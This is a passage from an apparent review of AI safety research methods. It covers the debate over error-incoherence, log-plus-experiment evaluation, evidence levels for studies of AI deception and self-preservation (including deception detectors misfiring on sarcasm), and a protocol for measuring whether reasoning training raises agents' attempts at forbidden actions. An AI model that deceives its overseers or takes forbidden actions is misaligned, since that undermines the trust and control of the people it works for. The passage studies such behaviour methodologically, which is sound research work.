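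For the other part of the study, the researchers trained their own models, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate each step of an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, and differences between questions can't explain that rise. It also rose with model size, because bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

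The small models all learned the same task from the same kind of data, so developers' choices can't explain why size mattered. But the largest Qwen3 model had 6,400 times as many weights as the largest of these small models. The two parts also measure different kinds of variance. A small model always took the same step from the same point, so its variance came from different starting points, while Qwen3's came from repeated answers to one question. Even full agreement between the two parts would therefore have been weaker support than the shared term "variance" suggests.

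In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objected that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. It rates a nearly perfect model as very incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same wrong answer. RobertM also thought the results on model size were mixed at best, and that experiments on tiny models couldn't support conclusions about superintelligent ones.

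The arithmetic of the software test supports the first objection. If a model passes one check with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that improved from passing 10% of the time to 90% would become nine times as "incoherent" on that check. Over many checks, the measure is the average pass rate weighted by how often the model fails each check, so improvement can raise or lower it.

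One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent in their revised blog post. They still consider its association with longer reasoning and action their most robust finding. That finding is correlational, and the comparison of designs gives little support to a general effect of model size.

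### What a small experiment adds to usage logs

Developers also have logs of how people use their models, but users choose which model to use. Someone who dislikes risk may choose a cautious model and also rate every answer harshly, which would make that model look worse than it is. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) propose combining such logs with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and with a simulator that reruns each model on stored requests.

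The simulator shows what each model would have answered, and the experiment shows how users rate such answers when they haven't chosen the model. Suppose that, for a certain request, users in the experiment give cautious answers an average rating of 0.8 and reckless ones 0.3. If reruns show that model A answers cautiously 70% of the time and model B 40%, their expected ratings are

A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

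B: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to identify these values. The logs can reduce random error, but they can't correct the bias in users' choices. In a test on news summaries, the researchers measured how far the recommended model's score fell short of the best available. With 20 randomised ratings, the shortfall was 0.0170 without logs and 0.0128 with the best use of 2,000 log entries. With 200 randomised ratings, it was slightly smaller without logs (0.0121 against 0.0128). The summaries were real, but the researchers simulated how users chose models.

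The method identifies the effect of giving users one model instead of another. It doesn't identify the effect of a property such as reasoning training, because random assignment doesn't remove the other differences in how developers trained the models. The method also assumes a single request and answer, and that the user influences the output only through what the stored request contains. A long session with an agent usually breaks this assumption, since the user keeps responding. The requests in the experiment also have to match those of the population of interest, or the result needs the reweighting described above.

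### Levels of evidence and Hill's considerations

*Position* (2026) is about research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. It distinguishes three levels of evidence based on what researchers can claim from a result.

| Level | What it establishes | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A behaviour occurs at a certain rate in a stated setting | Monitoring and further study |
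| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a harmful consequence in realistic use | A stronger case for restrictions |
| Causal-mechanistic | A specific factor causes the behaviour, as shown by intervening on it and testing other explanations | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

A study can show what causes a behaviour (the causal level) without showing that the behaviour harms anyone (the functional level). The cause can be a training signal, a prompt or something inside the model.

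Under the paper's checklist, researchers define the behaviour in writing and list two to five other explanations before they begin. They include negative controls (cases that look like the behaviour but aren't) and check any AI grader against human labels. For a causal claim, they intervene, measure whether the model's general ability has changed, and test whether the intervention affects the target behaviour more than related ones.

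The paper's experiment shows why negative controls matter. It tested existing deception detectors, which read a model's internal activations, on sarcasm, on answers to the instruction "wrong answers only", and on lines the model was asked to recite. The detectors often flagged these harmless cases as deceptive.

The paper discusses the objection that demands for more evidence have delayed action before, for example on tobacco. According to the paper, behavioural evidence can already justify precautions, but uncertain evidence should still be described as uncertain. A greater weakness for comparisons across models is that the checklist has no item on how many of the models share a base model, although it covers how many answers and judgements researchers collected.

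In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill discussed a similar problem, how to judge whether an association in epidemiology is causal. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* lists his nine considerations as strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose and response, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. Hill did not mean them as a checklist. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* quotes his warning that none can give "indisputable evidence" and that none is indispensable. Hill's considerations help readers weigh everything known about one possible cause, whereas the levels in *Position* limit what a researcher may claim from a given type of study.

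Experiments are the kind of causal evidence that carries over best to AI models, because researchers can give a property to one copy of a model and withhold it from another. They can also vary the amount, for example by training copies on 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 reasoning problems. If unsafe behaviour rose steadily with the number of problems, the rise would be hard to attribute to anything but the training. The same trend across released models is weaker evidence, because developers that do more reasoning training may also differ in other ways.

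The strength of an association is less useful here than it was for smoking. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Hill argued that anything else strong enough to explain the excess of lung cancer among smokers should be easy to detect. In AI, the strongest alternative explanations are often training choices that companies keep secret. Plausibility is also weak evidence, because it is easy to imagine a mechanism in either direction. For example, a more capable model might be better at recognising harm or better at carrying it out.

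Although training comes before testing, unsafe behaviour can also affect how a model is trained. A developer that finds unsafe behaviour in an early checkpoint may add safety training. If the extra training doesn't fully solve the problem, models with more safety training could look less safe.

Consistency across studies is the consideration most likely to mislead. If five studies test mostly the same Llama and Qwen models, their errors will be similar. If those errors correlate at 0.8, the five studies are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent studies by the design-effect formula. Hill made much the same point about repeating one form of inquiry, and gave more weight to "similar results reached in quite different ways". For AI models, that means using different study designs, graders and model lineages.

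### A protocol for reasoning training and unsafe actions

Existing comparisons conflict on whether reasoning training makes models less safe, and few of them involve agents. Researchers could study the effect on agents in three ways, depending on their resources.

Each version can measure the same outcome, the share of scenarios in which an agent attempts an action that its instructions forbid. Failed attempts count too. Graders score the recorded actions without seeing the reasoning or knowing which model produced them. Where possible, every model runs with deliberation on and off. Each model also does harmless tasks to show whether it still works.

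In the ideal experiment, researchers pretrain many base models on varied data, up to the largest size in commercial use. They copy each model and choose at random which copies receive reasoning training. The other copies train for equally long on the same problems but learn to answer directly, so the comparison separates the effect of reasoning from that of additional training. Half of each group then receives light safety training, and the other half receives thorough safety training. The researchers repeat every combination with several seeds and estimate the effect of reasoning training at each level of safety training, so others can reweight the two estimates.

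The affordable version starts from eight public base models by different developers and uses only light safety training. Suppose that repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what Chang and colleagues' figures for small models imply, and that the true effect varies between base models with a standard deviation of 4. With four runs per condition, the average effect has a standard error of

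√((4² + 2 × 2²/4) / 8) = 1.5 points.

Unlimited runs on the same eight base models would lower this only to 1.4. Spreading the same 64 runs over 16 base models would lower it to 1.1, so adding base models lowers it more than adding seeds.

The cross-sectional version involves no training. Researchers collect released models from as many developers as possible, including any pairs built from the same base model. They give each developer its own baseline and adjust for release date, but not for the finished model's capability, because it may be a mediator. They repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time and report how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result.

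With invented results, the three versions would license these sentences.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Ideal | In models of the kinds tested, this reasoning training raises the rate of unsafe actions by 5 points after light safety training and by 1 point after thorough safety training. |
| Affordable | In public base models of this size with light safety training, this reasoning training raised the rate by an average of 5 points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5). |
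| Cross-sectional | Among released models from the same developer and period, those with reasoning training had a rate 4 points higher, which unrecorded differences in training could explain. |

In *Position*'s terms, the cross-sectional version is a behavioural claim, and the other two are causal claims about a training method. None of them shows which process inside the model is responsible. The affordable version would give a developer reason to test its own reasoning recipe before release, but the developer couldn't use it to predict the effect on a frontier model with thorough safety training. The cross-sectional version could help a regulator decide which released models to test first, whatever caused the difference between them.
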